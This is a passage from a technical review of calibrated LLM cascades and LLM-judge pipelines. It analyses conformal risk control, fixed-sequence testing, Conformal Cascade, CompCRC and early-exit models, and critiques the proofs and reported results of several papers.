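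In the worst case, the second judge's chance of certifying a bad threshold is its share of delta multiplied by the number of thresholds the first judge could have ended up with. The real effect is probably much smaller. If the designer tests many closely spaced thresholds, only a few queries lie between the last threshold that passes and the first that fails.

Using a fresh calibration split for each judge would repair the proof. The designer sets the first judge's threshold on one split, runs that judge on a second split, and calibrates the second judge on the pairs the first one defers. The first threshold then does not depend on the second split, so the deferred pairs are independent draws from the population the second judge will receive.

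This repair leaves few labelled pairs for the later judges. In the experiment on chatbot answers described below, about 85% of pairs reached the second judge and 48% reached the third. Splitting the 500 labelled pairs three ways would leave the third judge about 80. It accepted roughly 23% of the pairs it received, so it would accept about 18 of these. Even with no errors, it would need to accept 21 to pass at the experiment's 15% limit.

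To keep each judge's calibration set as large as before, the designer would need 500 labels for the first judge, 425 for the second and 240 for the third. The total would be 1,165 labels instead of 500, if people label only the deferred pairs in the later splits.

Two other repairs need no new split. One is to make the later tests strict enough for every possible earlier outcome. If the first judge could end up with any of 20 thresholds, the second judge uses delta/60 instead of delta/3. At a 10% error limit, it then needs 61 error-free verdicts instead of 33.

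The other is to exclude the affected pairs from the second judge, both in calibration and in use. In the example, queries that score between 0.85 and 0.90 would skip the second model and go straight to the fallback or a human. The second model would then receive only queries below 0.85, for which the calibration data are ordinary draws. The designer loses some coverage, but not much if the thresholds are close together.

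### Simulated Annotators

The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but a better score lets the judges accept more pairs. Jung and colleagues found that the usual scores overstate how often people will agree with a judge. GPT-4-turbo's stated probabilities on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, had an average calibration error of about 22 percentage points.

Their alternative, Simulated Annotators, has the judge imitate several people. Each prompt contains a few example verdicts (typically five) from one human annotator, followed by the new pair. The judge answers one such prompt for each of five annotators. The method averages the five sets of probabilities, takes the answer with the higher average as the verdict, and uses that average as the confidence score. If the simulated annotators disagree, the score is low.

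This reduced GPT-4-turbo's calibration error on AlpacaEval from 21.7 to 9.5 points. Most of the improvement seems to come from adding examples and averaging several runs rather than from imitating people, because the error still fell to 11.3 points when Jung and colleagues replaced the example verdicts with coin flips. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with competing summaries, the error fell from 19.6 points to 7.9 with random verdicts and to 3.9 with real ones.

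The score partly reflects human disagreement. Jung and colleagues collected three to five new human verdicts on each pair of chatbot answers in a sample. On pairs the cascade had judged, an average of 90.2% of annotators chose the majority answer, compared with 81.5% on pairs where it had abstained. The two sets of pairs didn't differ significantly in the relative length or word overlap of the answers.

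### What the original experiments found

The cascade ran from Mistral-7B through GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4-turbo. The results for TL;DR and ChatArena, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, come from the 1,000 random splits described earlier, with 500 calibration pairs each and delta set to 0.1. Auto-J, a smaller benchmark that also allows ties, had 392 calibration pairs.

| Data set | Target agreement | Coverage | Runs that met the target | GPT-4's share of accepted verdicts | Pairs that reached GPT-4 |
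|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 43.5% | about 69% |
| ChatArena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 17.5% | about 48% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 28.9% | about 70% |

*The last column follows from the coverage and the shares of accepted verdicts.*

On ChatArena, GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the accepted verdicts, but it ran on every pair that the other two judges declined, which was nearly half of all pairs, and abstained on most of them. The cascade therefore reduced the use of GPT-4 by about 52%. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025), which applies the same calibration to general two-model cascades, incorrectly cites this reduction as up to 82.5%.

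The API costs show the same thing. Jung and colleagues set the cost of judging every ChatArena pair once with GPT-4 to 1. They counted only calls to OpenAI's models, so Mistral-7B was treated as free.

| Method on ChatArena | Target | Coverage | Relative API cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one simulated annotator, no abstention | none | 100% | 1.00 |
| Cascade, one simulated annotator | 85% | 60.9% | 0.66 |
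| Cascade, five simulated annotators | 85% | 63.2% | 2.85 |
| GPT-4, five simulated annotators, no abstention | none | 100% | 5.00 |
| Cascade, one simulated annotator | 80% | 77.6% | 0.22 |
| Cascade without GPT-4, one simulated annotator | 80% | 68.3% | 0.13 |

Using five simulated annotators instead of one more than quadrupled the cost and raised coverage by 2.3 points. The five-annotator cascade is cheaper than GPT-4 only if GPT-4 answers at least three times per pair. Even with one annotator, the cascade cost 0.66 units at the 85% target and judged 61% of the pairs. That is 1.08 units per accepted verdict, slightly more than one GPT-4 call. In return, the user gets higher agreement with people, since GPT-4 alone agreed with them on only 77.8% of pairs.

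Lowering the target to 80% cut the cost by two-thirds. The cascade that used the open model Mixtral-8×7B as its middle judge, and did not use GPT-4, also met that target in 90.8% of runs, compared with 13.9% for GPT-4 without abstention.

#### The point-estimate comparison

GPT-4 alone met the target about half the time with a *point-estimate* threshold, the lowest threshold that meets the target in the calibration sample (see the previous section). The weaker judges did little better alone. On ChatArena, GPT-3.5 met the target in 57.2% of runs and covered 40.5% of pairs. On TL;DR, it met the target in 79.0% of runs but covered only 9.4% of pairs. Mistral-7B covered 5.6% of pairs on TL;DR and none on ChatArena.

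The Mistral-7B figures are odd because, in the cascade, the same model judged about 16% of all TL;DR pairs and 15% of ChatArena pairs under a stricter test. Any threshold that passes the binomial test also has an observed error rate below the limit, so the point-estimate rule should accept at least as many pairs as the test does if both use the same score. The baselines probably used a different score, such as the model's raw probability. If so, the comparison mixes the effect of testing with the effect of a better score.

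The agreement rates are also closer to the target than 500 labels should allow. On ChatArena, the five-annotator cascade averaged 85.8% agreement against a target of 85%. At 63.2% coverage, it would accept about 316 of the 500 calibration pairs. A single test of all 316 at delta/3 would require at least 88.9% agreement, or at most 35 disagreements. If the true agreement were 85.8%, the sample would pass only about 6% of the time, and dividing the pairs among three tests would make passing even harder.

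A typical run of the algorithm as printed should therefore have been several points above the target, with lower coverage. The experiments may have used more calibration data or a looser test than described. This doesn't affect the theorem, but if the experiments didn't run the algorithm as printed, their 91% success rate can't confirm that it works.

### Newer judges

The coverage and cost figures depend on the three original judges, which date from 2023 and 2024 and are several generations old. The proof holds regardless of which judges are used.

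In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) reran the method with newer open models. They kept the 500 calibration pairs, delta at 0.1 and 1,000 random splits, and set the target at 85% agreement on four data sets. They also trained a small neural network to replace the Simulated Annotators score. The network takes the judge's probabilities under many sets of example verdicts and learns to rank right verdicts above wrong ones. The table gives the share of runs that met the target.

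| Data set | Llama3-8B → Qwen2.5-72B → GPT-OSS-120B, original score | Same cascade, learned score | Mistral-7B → Llama3-70B → GPT-OSS-120B, original score | Same cascade, learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 94.8% | 72.8% | 82.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 46.9% | 51.6% | 37.0% | 42.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 92.7% | 74.0% | 77.9% |
| TL;DR | 73.6% | 79.2% | 59.0% | 64.3% |

The original score fell short of the promised 90% in six of eight cases. The learned score raised the result in all eight, but the same six remained below 90%.

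Jin and colleagues attribute the failures to confidence scores that don't rise steadily with human agreement. This can't be the whole explanation, because fixed-sequence testing is valid even when the error rate doesn't rise steadily. An uneven score should reduce coverage without breaking the guarantee.

Some of the failures may be runs that accepted nothing. Jung and colleagues report 0% success for a baseline with 0% coverage, which suggests that they counted empty runs as failures, and Jin and colleagues followed their protocol. But one cascade in the new experiments, using the judges' raw probabilities, accepted 58.6% of the HH-RLHF pairs and met the target in none of its 1,000 runs. Random splits satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and the reuse of calibration data affects too few pairs to explain a failure every time. More likely, the thresholds came from something other than the published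 procedure. Until someone finds the discrepancy, these results are stronger evidence against the available implementations than against the theory.

#### More than two candidate answers

A judge may also have to pick the best of many answers, which spreads the probability over more options and makes confidence harder to interpret. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, address this by having each judge work in two steps. The judge first forms a shortlist, sized on calibration data so that it contains the human favourite at least 90% of the time. It then picks one answer from the shortlist if that answer's lead over the others exceeds a tested threshold, with at most 10% error when the favourite is on the list. Together the two steps guarantee at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% agreement.

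That product needs a further assumption. The 90% for the shortlist is an average over all queries, and the judge accepts only some of them. Li and colleagues assume that the favourite is missing from the shortlist no more often among accepted queries than among all queries. They support this with measurements but don't prove it. They also use the same calibration set for both steps, which is probably a minor problem because the first step chooses only a whole number, the length of the shortlist.

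With ten candidate summaries per query, the five cascades met the 81% target in 91% to 94% of runs and covered 74% to 81% of queries. The strongest single judge, GPT-OSS-120B, covered 70%. Cascades calibrated with the original method met the target in only 64% to 68% of runs.

However, the figures for the original method look unreliable. When Llama-3-8B alone judged chatbot answers, agreement averaged 74% over the runs with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, yet 47.6% of runs reportedly reached 81%. With that average and spread, at most about 13% of runs could have reached 81%. The improvement over the original method is therefore hard to measure from these results.

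#### Current models

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tests cascades that include current models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It chooses the thresholds on one part of the data and measures the result on another (cross-fitting). On seven of its test panels, a cascade matched the measured accuracy of the best language-model judge at 5.6% to 46.8% of the cost. These results put no bound on future error.

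Keeping the two parts of the data separate also gives a less optimistic estimate of accuracy. On one set of pairs, the cascade trailed the best single judge by 1.4 points with the threshold that was best in hindsight, and by 3.0 points with cross-fitted thresholds.

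## Can one error budget be divided among the stages?

Accepted-error risk adds up across stages, so a designer can divide the total unequally instead of setting the same limit for every stage, as Cascaded Selective Evaluation does. For example, a total error budget of 5% can be split into 3% for the small model and 2% for the large one. The cascade in the earlier example of 1,000 queries would meet both limits, because its small model contributed 2.1% and its large model 1.2%.

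To state this exactly, let Z₁ equal 1 if the first stage accepts a wrong answer to a query, and 0 otherwise. Define Z₂ and so on in the same way for the later stages, up to Z_K for the last of K stages. At most one of these numbers is 1 for any query, so averaging their sum gives

accepted-error risk = E[Z₁] + E[Z₂] + … + E[Z_K]

where E is the average over all queries. The equation holds even if the models tend to fail on the same queries. If the designer picks shares that add up to alpha and keeps each stage's contribution within its share, the total is at most alpha.

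The hard part is keeping the contributions within their shares, because each one depends on the thresholds of the earlier stages.

### How a stricter threshold can add errors

Suppose the small model answers a query correctly with a score of 0.92, and the large model would answer it wrongly with a score of 0.97. If the small model's threshold is 0.90, the user gets the correct answer. Raising that threshold to 0.95 sends the query to the large model, which returns the wrong answer, so the loss rises from 0 to 1.

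The total error rate can also rise. Say 60 of 1,000 queries score between 0.90 and 0.95, and the small model gets three of them wrong. After the change, the large model receives all 60, accepts 50 and gets five wrong. The small model's contribution to the error rate falls by 0.3 percentage points and the large model's rises by 0.5, so the total rises by 0.2 points. A large model will often do better than this, but Angelopoulos and colleagues' proof of conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises on any query.

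The designer can still keep one undivided budget. One way is to fix all the earlier thresholds on separate data and calibrate only the last. No later model can accept the queries deferred at the last threshold, so raising it can only remove accepted errors, and conformal risk control applies again. The strictest setting on the list should be "accept nothing at any stage". Another way is fixed-sequence testing, which doesn't require the loss to fall as the thresholds rise. The designer lists pairs of thresholds in advance, from the most cautious to the least, and tests the total accepted-error risk of each pair in turn.

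Searching every combination with the conformal counting rule is riskier. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* bounds how far the average risk can exceed alpha. For 100 combinations, such as ten values for each of two thresholds, the bound is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 labelled queries, 1.8 points with 10,000, and 0.6 points with 100,000. A matching lower bound in the same paper rules out a faster rate for this selection rule.

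### Accepting a prediction set with one answer

Dou and colleagues avoid the joint search by giving each stage a guarantee that doesn't depend on which queries reach it. Their method, Conformal Cascade, replaces the confidence threshold with a prediction set. A stage accepts when the set contains exactly one answer and defers when it contains several or none.

To calibrate a stage, the designer has the model answer each of n calibration queries 16 times and records how often it gives the right answer. An answer's score is 1 minus its share of the 16 samples, so more frequent answers score lower. The designer sorts the scores of the right answers from lowest to highest and uses the one at position (1 − alpha) × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff. With 199 calibration queries and alpha at 10%, the cutoff is the 180th lowest score.

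For a new query, the prediction set contains every candidate answer that scores at or below the cutoff. The right answer's score is equally likely to take any of the 200 ranks, so the set contains the right answer with probability at least 90%.

Dou and colleagues illustrate the rule with a four-choice question:

| Answer | Samples out of 16 | Score | In the set at cutoff 0.50 | In the set at cutoff 0.80 |
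|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.375 | yes | yes |
| B | 4 | 0.75 | no | yes |
| C | 1 | 0.9375 | no | no |
| D | 1 | 0.9375 | no | no |

At a cutoff of 0.50, an answer needs at least eight samples to qualify. Only A does, so the stage returns it. At 0.80, four samples are enough, so B also qualifies and the stage defers. A smaller alpha selects a later score in the sorted list, which raises the cutoff, enlarges the sets and defers more queries. Dou and colleagues reverse this relation when they describe the 0.50 cutoff as the result of a small alpha.

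The error bound has a short proof:

1. If a stage accepts a wrong answer, its set contains only that answer, so the right answer is missing.
2. Over all queries, including those that never reach the stage, the right answer is missing from that stage's set with probability at most alpha.
3. So each stage contributes at most alpha to accepted-error risk, and K stages contribute at most K × alpha.

The last step is a union bound, which adds up the stages' separate probabilities, as Cascaded Selective Evaluation does with its shares of delta. A union bound doesn't require independence, so every stage can use the same calibration set. Every stage also calibrates on all the queries, which avoids the earlier method's problem with filtered data.

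For a total error budget of 5% over two stages, the designer can set alpha to 2.5% at each stage or split the budget unequally, such as 4% and 1%. Some of the budget is wasted, because the large model's 2.5% share has to cover every query for which its prediction set lacks the right answer, even if only 30% of queries reach that model.

### The assumption behind the tighter bound

Dou and colleagues also state that the whole cascade misses the right answer at a rate of at most alpha, whatever the number of stages. This bound needs an extra assumption, which they call selection preservation. It requires that, for each stage, the final sets produced there contain the right answer at least 1 − alpha of the time. Each query has one final set, so the cascade's miss rate is a weighted average of the stages' miss rates, which are all at most alpha.

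They consider the assumption plausible because a stage decides whether to accept without seeing the right answer. But the size of a set helps predict whether it is wrong. Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, point out that a set containing every candidate can't miss the right answer, so all the misses are among the smaller sets. Suppose a model's sets miss the right answer on 100 of 1,000 queries, or 10%. If 600 sets contain every candidate and the other 400 contain a single answer, 100 of those 400 answers are wrong, or 25%.

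This matters most when there are only two candidate answers. Apart from empty sets, the stage then defers only when its set contains both answers, so every miss is among the answers it accepts. On PIQA, a benchmark of two-choice questions about everyday physics, the small Llama model accepted 80.3% of questions at alpha = 10%. If its sets missed the correct answer 10% of the time overall and none were empty, about 12.5% of its accepted answers were wrong.

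Two methods correct for this selection effect. In *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024), Gazin, Heller and colleagues take a batch of queries, select those that can have small enough sets, and build the sets at a stricter level. If they select 40% of the queries, they build the sets at a 4% level so that a 10% limit applies to the share of selected sets that miss. Solomon and colleagues choose which queries to report and which sets to give them in a single calibrated step, and offer a variant for queries that arrive one at a time. Conformal Cascade uses neither correction.

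Dou and colleagues' own results count against the assumption. They ran two-stage cascades from four families of open models on 18 multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how often the final set lacked the right answer. Under the assumption, this miss rate should be at most alpha, apart from chance variation. At alpha = 10%, the Llama cascade missed on 13.0% of questions in MedMCQA, a medical exam benchmark, and on 13.8% in PIQA, the highest rate among the 72 combinations of model family and benchmark. Both rates are well below the proved limit of 20%.

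Dou and colleagues calculate that the MedMCQA excess is 5.4 standard errors, but they count only the chance variation in the test questions. The choice of calibration questions adds more variation, and with roughly 1,255 of them, the excess is closer to three standard errors. At alpha = 20%, the same cascade missed on 25.4% of questions, about four standard errors above the target. A designer who needs a guarantee should therefore use K × alpha as the cascade's error bound.

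### The accuracy comparison

Dou and colleagues compared Conformal Cascade with cascades that defer when the 16 samples disagree too much, when their entropy is high, or at random. Conformal Cascade was more accurate in 49 of the 72 comparisons, equally accurate in six and less accurate in 17.

Dou and colleagues tuned both their own method and its rivals on the test questions. For each comparison, they reported the most accurate of 15 settings for their method and of 12 for the rivals. An operator has to choose a setting before seeing the answers and would usually do worse. None of the 12 rival settings sends every query to the large model, which is hard to beat when the small model is weak. The new method's margin was at least one percentage point in 24 of its 49 wins. One of the largest margins, 4.3 points on the graduate science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, amounts to six questions out of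 139.

Removing rare answers from the prediction set doesn't explain these gains either, although Dou and colleagues say it improves on a plain vote among the samples. The cascade returns the most frequent answer, which is in every non-empty prediction set. At any given stage, Conformal Cascade therefore gives the same answer as a plain vote, apart from ties, so it can only gain by deferring different queries.

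Yet Dou and colleagues report differences between the cascade and a plain vote over the same samples even where the cascade deferred every question. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, the Llama cascade sent every question to the large model and got 7.2% of the hardest ones right, against 3.4% for the vote. On AGI-Eval, a collection of standardised exams, the Phi cascade also deferred everything, but scored 45.7% against 51.0% for the vote. Dou and colleagues blame this loss on their fallback rule, which should have returned the same answers as the vote. Tie-breaking or unreadable responses may explain the differences, but the prediction sets can't, so the 49 wins are weak evidence for deferring by set size.

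### When nothing is accepted

Conformal Cascade's bound leaves out fallback answers, which the last model gives when its own set doesn't contain exactly one answer. These seem to be more common than Dou and colleagues suggest. At alpha = 10%, 22 of the 72 combinations had a miss rate of 0.0%, and in all 22 the small model accepted nothing.

The likely reason is that the sets contained every candidate. If a model fails to produce the right answer even once in 16 samples on more than 10% of calibration queries, the cutoff rises to 1. Every possible answer then qualifies, so the set always includes the right one, but the model never accepts an answer. This seems to have happened to both Llama models on MMLU-Pro. The cascade got about 44% of the questions wrong, but its accepted-error risk was zero because the fallback rule gave every answer.

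Sun and colleagues ran a three-stage version on 300 MMLU questions, and 41 went to the fallback. They set alpha to 45% at each stage, so the proved bound was 135%, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

### Testing a frozen cascade stage by stage

Sun and colleagues' own method, CompCRC, searches freely for good thresholds, freezes them and then tests the result on fresh queries. For each benchmark, they divided the labelled queries as follows:

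| Queries | Use |
|---|---|
| 1,500 | Calibrating a simpler cascade as a baseline |
| 255 | Searching for budget shares and thresholds |
| 1,000 | Choosing one candidate cascade |
| 318, 318 and 384 | Testing the first, second and third stages |
| 300 | Reporting results |

The search tries eight rules for dividing the budget, alpha, among the stages in proportion to a weight for each stage. The rules cover every combination of three factors that can affect the weights, including none. The first factor raises the weight of cheaper stages. The second raises the weight of stages that few queries reach, doubling it for a stage that a quarter of queries reach. The third raises the weight of stages whose accepted answers have a higher error rate.

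For each rule, the search keeps the cheapest set of thresholds that stays within the budget shares on the 255 queries, is at least as accurate as the baseline and costs at most 1.5 times as much. The designer then picks the set with the lowest cost per unit of accuracy on the next 1,000 queries. The guarantee still holds, because it covers any division of the budget that the designer fixes before the test.

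For each stage, the test runs the whole frozen cascade on that stage's own test queries and counts the wrong answers the stage accepts. A stage with m such errors among n queries passes if (m + 1)/(n + 1) is at most its share of the error budget. With 318 queries and a 2% share, a stage can make at most five errors, because 6/319 is 1.88% and 7/319 is 2.19%. The designer deploys the cascade only if every stage passes, and otherwise uses a substitute policy chosen in advance.

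We can use the same numbers in the proof. We pool the 318 test queries with one future query and count the wrong answers that the stage would accept among all 319.

- With five or fewer errors in the group, the stage passes. The future query is one of the errors with probability at most 5/319.
- With exactly six, the stage passes only if the future query is itself an error, because only then do five remain in the test data. The probability of this is 6/319.
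- With seven or more, at least six remain in the test data, and the stage fails.

So the probability that the stage passes and then accepts a wrong answer to the future query is at most 6/319, which is within the stage's 2% share. The cascade can run only if all its stages pass, so each stage adds no more than its share to the probability of error, and the total is at most alpha.

The contributions can be added even if all three stages are tested on the same 1,020 queries. A stage with a 2% share would then pass with up to 19 errors, or 1.86% of the sample, instead of 1.57%.

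#### The price of dividing the budget

Once the thresholds are frozen, the designer doesn't need to divide the budget. A single test can count the accepted errors from every stage and compare the total with alpha. Sun and colleagues include such a test, Global-CRC, as a baseline. It gives the same guarantee for the whole cascade and is less strict, because one stage can use the part of the budget that another doesn't.

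In their results, a cascade with a 25% budget failed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, although its three test statistics added up to 18.2%. The third stage had made 11 errors on 384 queries, one more than its share allowed. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, a cascade with a 35% budget failed with a sum of 31.9% because its second stage was over its share. Testing each stage separately shows the designer which one to repair, but a single test of the total would provide the same counts without letting one stage fail the whole cascade.

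### What a pass guarantees

CompCRC's bound is an average over all the test samples the designer could have drawn. Samples on which the cascade fails count as zero risk, because the cascade doesn't run. The bound therefore doesn't limit the risk of a cascade that has passed.

Suppose a stage's true contribution is 3% and its share is 2%. It makes five or fewer errors on 318 queries, and so passes, in about 8% of samples. Averaged over all samples, the stage contributes 8% of 3%, or about 0.25%, far below its share. But whenever the cascade passes, the stage contributes 3%. In general, the average risk among cascades that pass can be as high as alpha divided by the probability of passing.

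The exact binomial test gives a more useful guarantee. To give an over-budget stage at most a 10% chance of passing, the designer can allow no more than two errors among the 318 queries, instead of five. If three stages split the 10% equally, each stage can have only one error.

### The evidence at a 45% budget

The 45% error budget in Sun and colleagues' main results was easy to meet. On MMLU, the smallest model alone got only 25.3% of questions wrong, so a cascade that accepted all of its answers would have stayed within the budget.

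| Benchmark | Smallest model alone, wrong | Middle model alone, wrong | CompCRC cascade, wrong | Lowest budget that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25.3% | 15.0% | 16.7% | 35% |
| GSM8K | 45.3% | 13.3% | 24.7% | 30% |
| HellaSwag | 58.3% | 30.7% | 35.0% | 40% |

The middle model alone beat the cascade on all three benchmarks at a lower cost, and its error rate was well below even the lowest error budgets that passed. Sun and colleagues chose to report a budget of 45% because both their method and the single test of the total passed at that level on every benchmark. They acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover a budget chosen after seeing which ones pass.

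CompCRC's advantage over the single test is small. On MMLU, CompCRC got 250 of 300 questions right and the single test got 246. Even if the two cascades differed on only four questions, all in CompCRC's favour, a split that one-sided, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in eight. CompCRC gained two questions on GSM8K and six on HellaSwag.

The MMLU data also raise doubts about exchangeability. In the three test sets, the stages' accepted errors added up to about 40% of queries. On the 300 final questions, the same cascade had an accepted-error risk of 16.7%. The difference is more than five standard errors, so the two groups of questions probably don't come from the same population. The shift did no harm because the later questions were easier. If they had been that much harder, the limit would have failed and the test would not have revealed it. On GSM8K and HellaSwag, the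 two figures agree to within three percentage points.

Excluding fallback answers from the risk had little effect on these results, because the deployed cascades used the fallback for only three questions, all from GSM8K. All three answers were wrong.

### A bound that doesn't follow

*RouteNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) claims a similar guarantee for a system that handles financial, legal and customer-service text. A router picks the first model, and the system defers the query to the next model if the answer's uncertainty score is too high. The score is the average probability that the model gave to tokens (pieces of text) other than the ones it generated.

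For each model and task, Guo and colleagues label 500 calibration answers as good enough or not. They then set the cutoff so that about 95% of the *good* answers have an uncertainty at or below it. They state that the model therefore accepts an inadequate answer on at most 5% of queries.

A cutoff set using only good answers limits how many good answers the system defers needlessly, but it can't limit how many inadequate answers get through. Suppose 400 of the 500 answers are good, and the cutoff is the 381st lowest uncertainty among those 400. If 60 of the 100 inadequate answers have uncertainty below the cutoff, the model accepts them all, and its accepted-error risk is 60/500, or 12%.

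Conformal risk control would fix this using the same labels. The designer would lower the cutoff until the model accepted at most 24 inadequate answers among the 500.

Guo and colleagues found that the system accepted inadequate answers at a rate of 4.2% (95% confidence interval 2.5% to 6.6%). In an eight-week pilot with about 5,000 queries a day, the rate was 4.8%. These figures may describe the system well, but they don't support the bound, because a model that gives inadequate answers to only 4% of queries stays below 5% with any cutoff.

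The rate also depended on the amount of calibration data, at 7.2% with 100 calibration answers and 5.8% with 250. A valid marginal guarantee would keep the average rate at or below 5% for every sample size, and both estimates are too imprecise to rule out a true average in that range.

Even a correct bound of this kind would cover only one model at a time. RouteNLP has four models, and the first three can defer. If each of those three has a 5% limit, the union bound only limits their combined accepted errors to 15% of queries, not counting the last model's errors.

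## What can be promised when the larger model also makes mistakes?

Suppose a small model and a large model answer the same 1,000 queries. The small model gets 150 wrong and the large model gets 80 wrong, including 60 that both get wrong. A cascade that defers every query makes 80 errors. One that always picked the better of the two answers would still make 60, so no rule for choosing between these answers can guarantee an error rate below 6%, however good its confidence scores are. The cascade can do better only by abstaining or by bringing in another model or a person.

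This floor applies when the guarantee covers every answer the user receives. Accepted-error risk has no such floor because it excludes the last stage's mistakes.

### When deferral replaces a right answer

The small model alone fails on 90 queries (150 − 60), and the large model alone fails on 20 (80 − 60). Deferring one of the 90 removes an error, but deferring one of the 20 adds one, because the large model's wrong answer replaces a right one. Deferring any of the other 890 queries doesn't change the number of errors.

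As the threshold rises, the cascade defers more queries, starting with those on which the small model is least confident. With invented but plausible scores, the errors might develop like this:

| Queries deferred | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers replaced | System errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| 200 | 60 | 1 | 91 |
| 400 | 85 | 4 | 69 |
| 700 | 89 | 12 | 73 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 20 | 80 |

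System error falls to 6.9% and then rises to 8%. At the best threshold, the system makes 11 fewer errors than the large model alone, because the small model answers 16 of the 20 queries that only the large model gets wrong.

When the larger model also makes mistakes, conformal risk control can't bound the cascade's error rate directly, because it requires that a query's loss never rise with the threshold. A higher threshold can now defer a query that the small model would have answered correctly to a larger model that gets it wrong. Deferring every query is also no longer a safe default, because the cascade exceeds a 7% error limit if the larger model errs on more than 7% of queries.

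Fixed-sequence testing still works, but the order of the tests matters more. With an error limit of 7.5%, a list that begins with "defer everything" will usually fail its first test and stop, even though thresholds that defer less meet the limit. The designer would need separate data to guess which threshold has the lowest error, and start with that one.

A cascade could also be more accurate than the large model and still not be certified at the large model's 8% error rate. With 1,000 labelled queries and delta at 0.1, the exact binomial test certifies an 8% limit only if the cascade makes 68 errors or fewer. At the best threshold in the table, it makes 69.

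### Comparing the cascade with the large model

A designer who already trusts the large model can promise something easier to prove, namely that the cascade stays close to it. There are three ways to measure the distance:

- *Disagreement* is the share of queries on which the cascade's answer differs from the large model's.
- *Lost answers* are the queries that the large model gets right and the cascade gets wrong.
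- The *accuracy gap* is the cascade's error rate minus the large model's.

Here are the same thresholds again, assuming that the two models give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong:

| Queries deferred | Disagreements | Lost answers | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 90 | +70 errors |
| 200 | 49 | 30 | +11 errors |
| 400 | 21 | 5 | −11 errors |
| 700 | 9 | 1 | −7 errors |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

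Disagreements, lost answers and the accuracy gap are all zero when the cascade defers everything, so deferring everything is again a safe default. Raising the threshold never increases disagreements or lost answers, because a deferred query gets the large model's own answer. Conformal risk control therefore applies to both. It doesn't apply to the accuracy gap, which can rise from −1 to 0 on a single query when that query is deferred.

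If the designer knows the large model's error rate, a relative promise also gives an absolute one. The cascade can be wrong only where the large model is wrong or where the cascade misses a query the large model would have answered correctly, so in the row with 400 deferred queries its error rate is at most 8% + 0.5% = 8.5%. *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives the general form, in which the loss against the truth is at most the tolerance plus the large model's loss. Measuring the large model's error rate still requires labelled data.

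Measuring disagreement requires no human labels. The designer runs both models on a few hundred logged queries and treats the large model's output as the reference. The drawback is that the small model's correct answers count as disagreements when the large model is wrong. With 400 queries deferred, this happens in 16 of the 21 disagreements. A 2% limit on disagreement would rule out this threshold, and moving to the next row would add four errors.

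### Stopping early inside one network

Some earlier work on relative guarantees concerns a cascade inside a single model. A language model normally passes each token through a stack of layers before predicting the next token. An early-exit model can stop partway and predict from there, so its first layers act as the small model and the full stack as the large one.

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) presents such a system, CALM, built on an eight-layer version of Google's T5 model. After each layer, CALM computes a confidence score, such as the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely tokens, and outputs the most likely token if the score reaches the threshold.

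When a model exits early on a token, it doesn't compute that token's deeper-layer states, which are needed to process later tokens. CALM instead copies the last computed state to the deeper layers. To test how much this copying reduces quality, Schuster and colleagues let an idealised version exit at the first layer whose prediction matched the full model's. It used an average of 1.53 layers per token and scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, compared with 38.32 for the full model.

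An error near the start of a text can also affect everything after it, so for the longer outputs CALM starts with a strict threshold and relaxes it as the text goes on. Calibration sets the single number that determines this schedule.

The guarantee applies to complete outputs and comes in two versions. *Textual consistency* limits the average dissimilarity between the early-exit text and the full model's text. This dissimilarity is a form of disagreement, so measuring it requires no labels. *Risk consistency* compares both texts with human-written references and limits how much worse the early-exit text is. In practice, the calculation counts an early-exit text that scores better than the full model's as a tie, so the measure resembles lost answers. Fixed-sequence testing makes either guarantee hold with 95% probability over draws of the calibration data.

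On news summaries, a risk tolerance of 0.05 let the model use an average of 1.73 of its eight decoder layers per token and run about 3.5 times as fast as the full model. With a risk tolerance of 0.02, it used 3.75 layers and ran about twice as fast. With a textual tolerance of 0.1, it needed 5.73 layers and ran only 1.4 times as fast, even though that tolerance is numerically larger. This is because a summary can differ a lot from the full model's without being worse, and textual consistency counts all of that difference as loss.

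The 0.05 tolerance is generous for this task. The full model scores only about 0.38, so the tolerance allows a loss of 13% of that score.

#### Crediting the early exits that do better

In *Fast yet Safe*, Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024) bound the accuracy gap between an early exit and the full model. Their loss is negative when the early exit is right and the last layer is wrong, a case researchers call overthinking. Counting these gains allows earlier exits under the same tolerance. They also bound a version of the gap for predicted probabilities, so the early exit's confidence stays about as reliable as the full model's.

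They tested four image classifiers on ImageNet with only 100 calibration images. With an accuracy gap of at most 5 points, the networks skipped about 46% of their layers on average under a high-probability guarantee (delta = 0.1) and about 61% under a marginal guarantee. In a task that labels every pixel of a street scene, the network skipped only 5% to 10% of its layers with most confidence scores at a tolerance of 0.01, compared with about 53% at 0.1.

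Jazbec and colleagues report larger savings than CALM on CALM's own tasks and attribute them to using an upper-confidence-bound method instead of Learn then Test. But on a finite list of thresholds, both methods search from the strictest to the loosest and stop at the first failure, so the extra savings probably come from a tighter statistical bound and from counting gains as well as losses.

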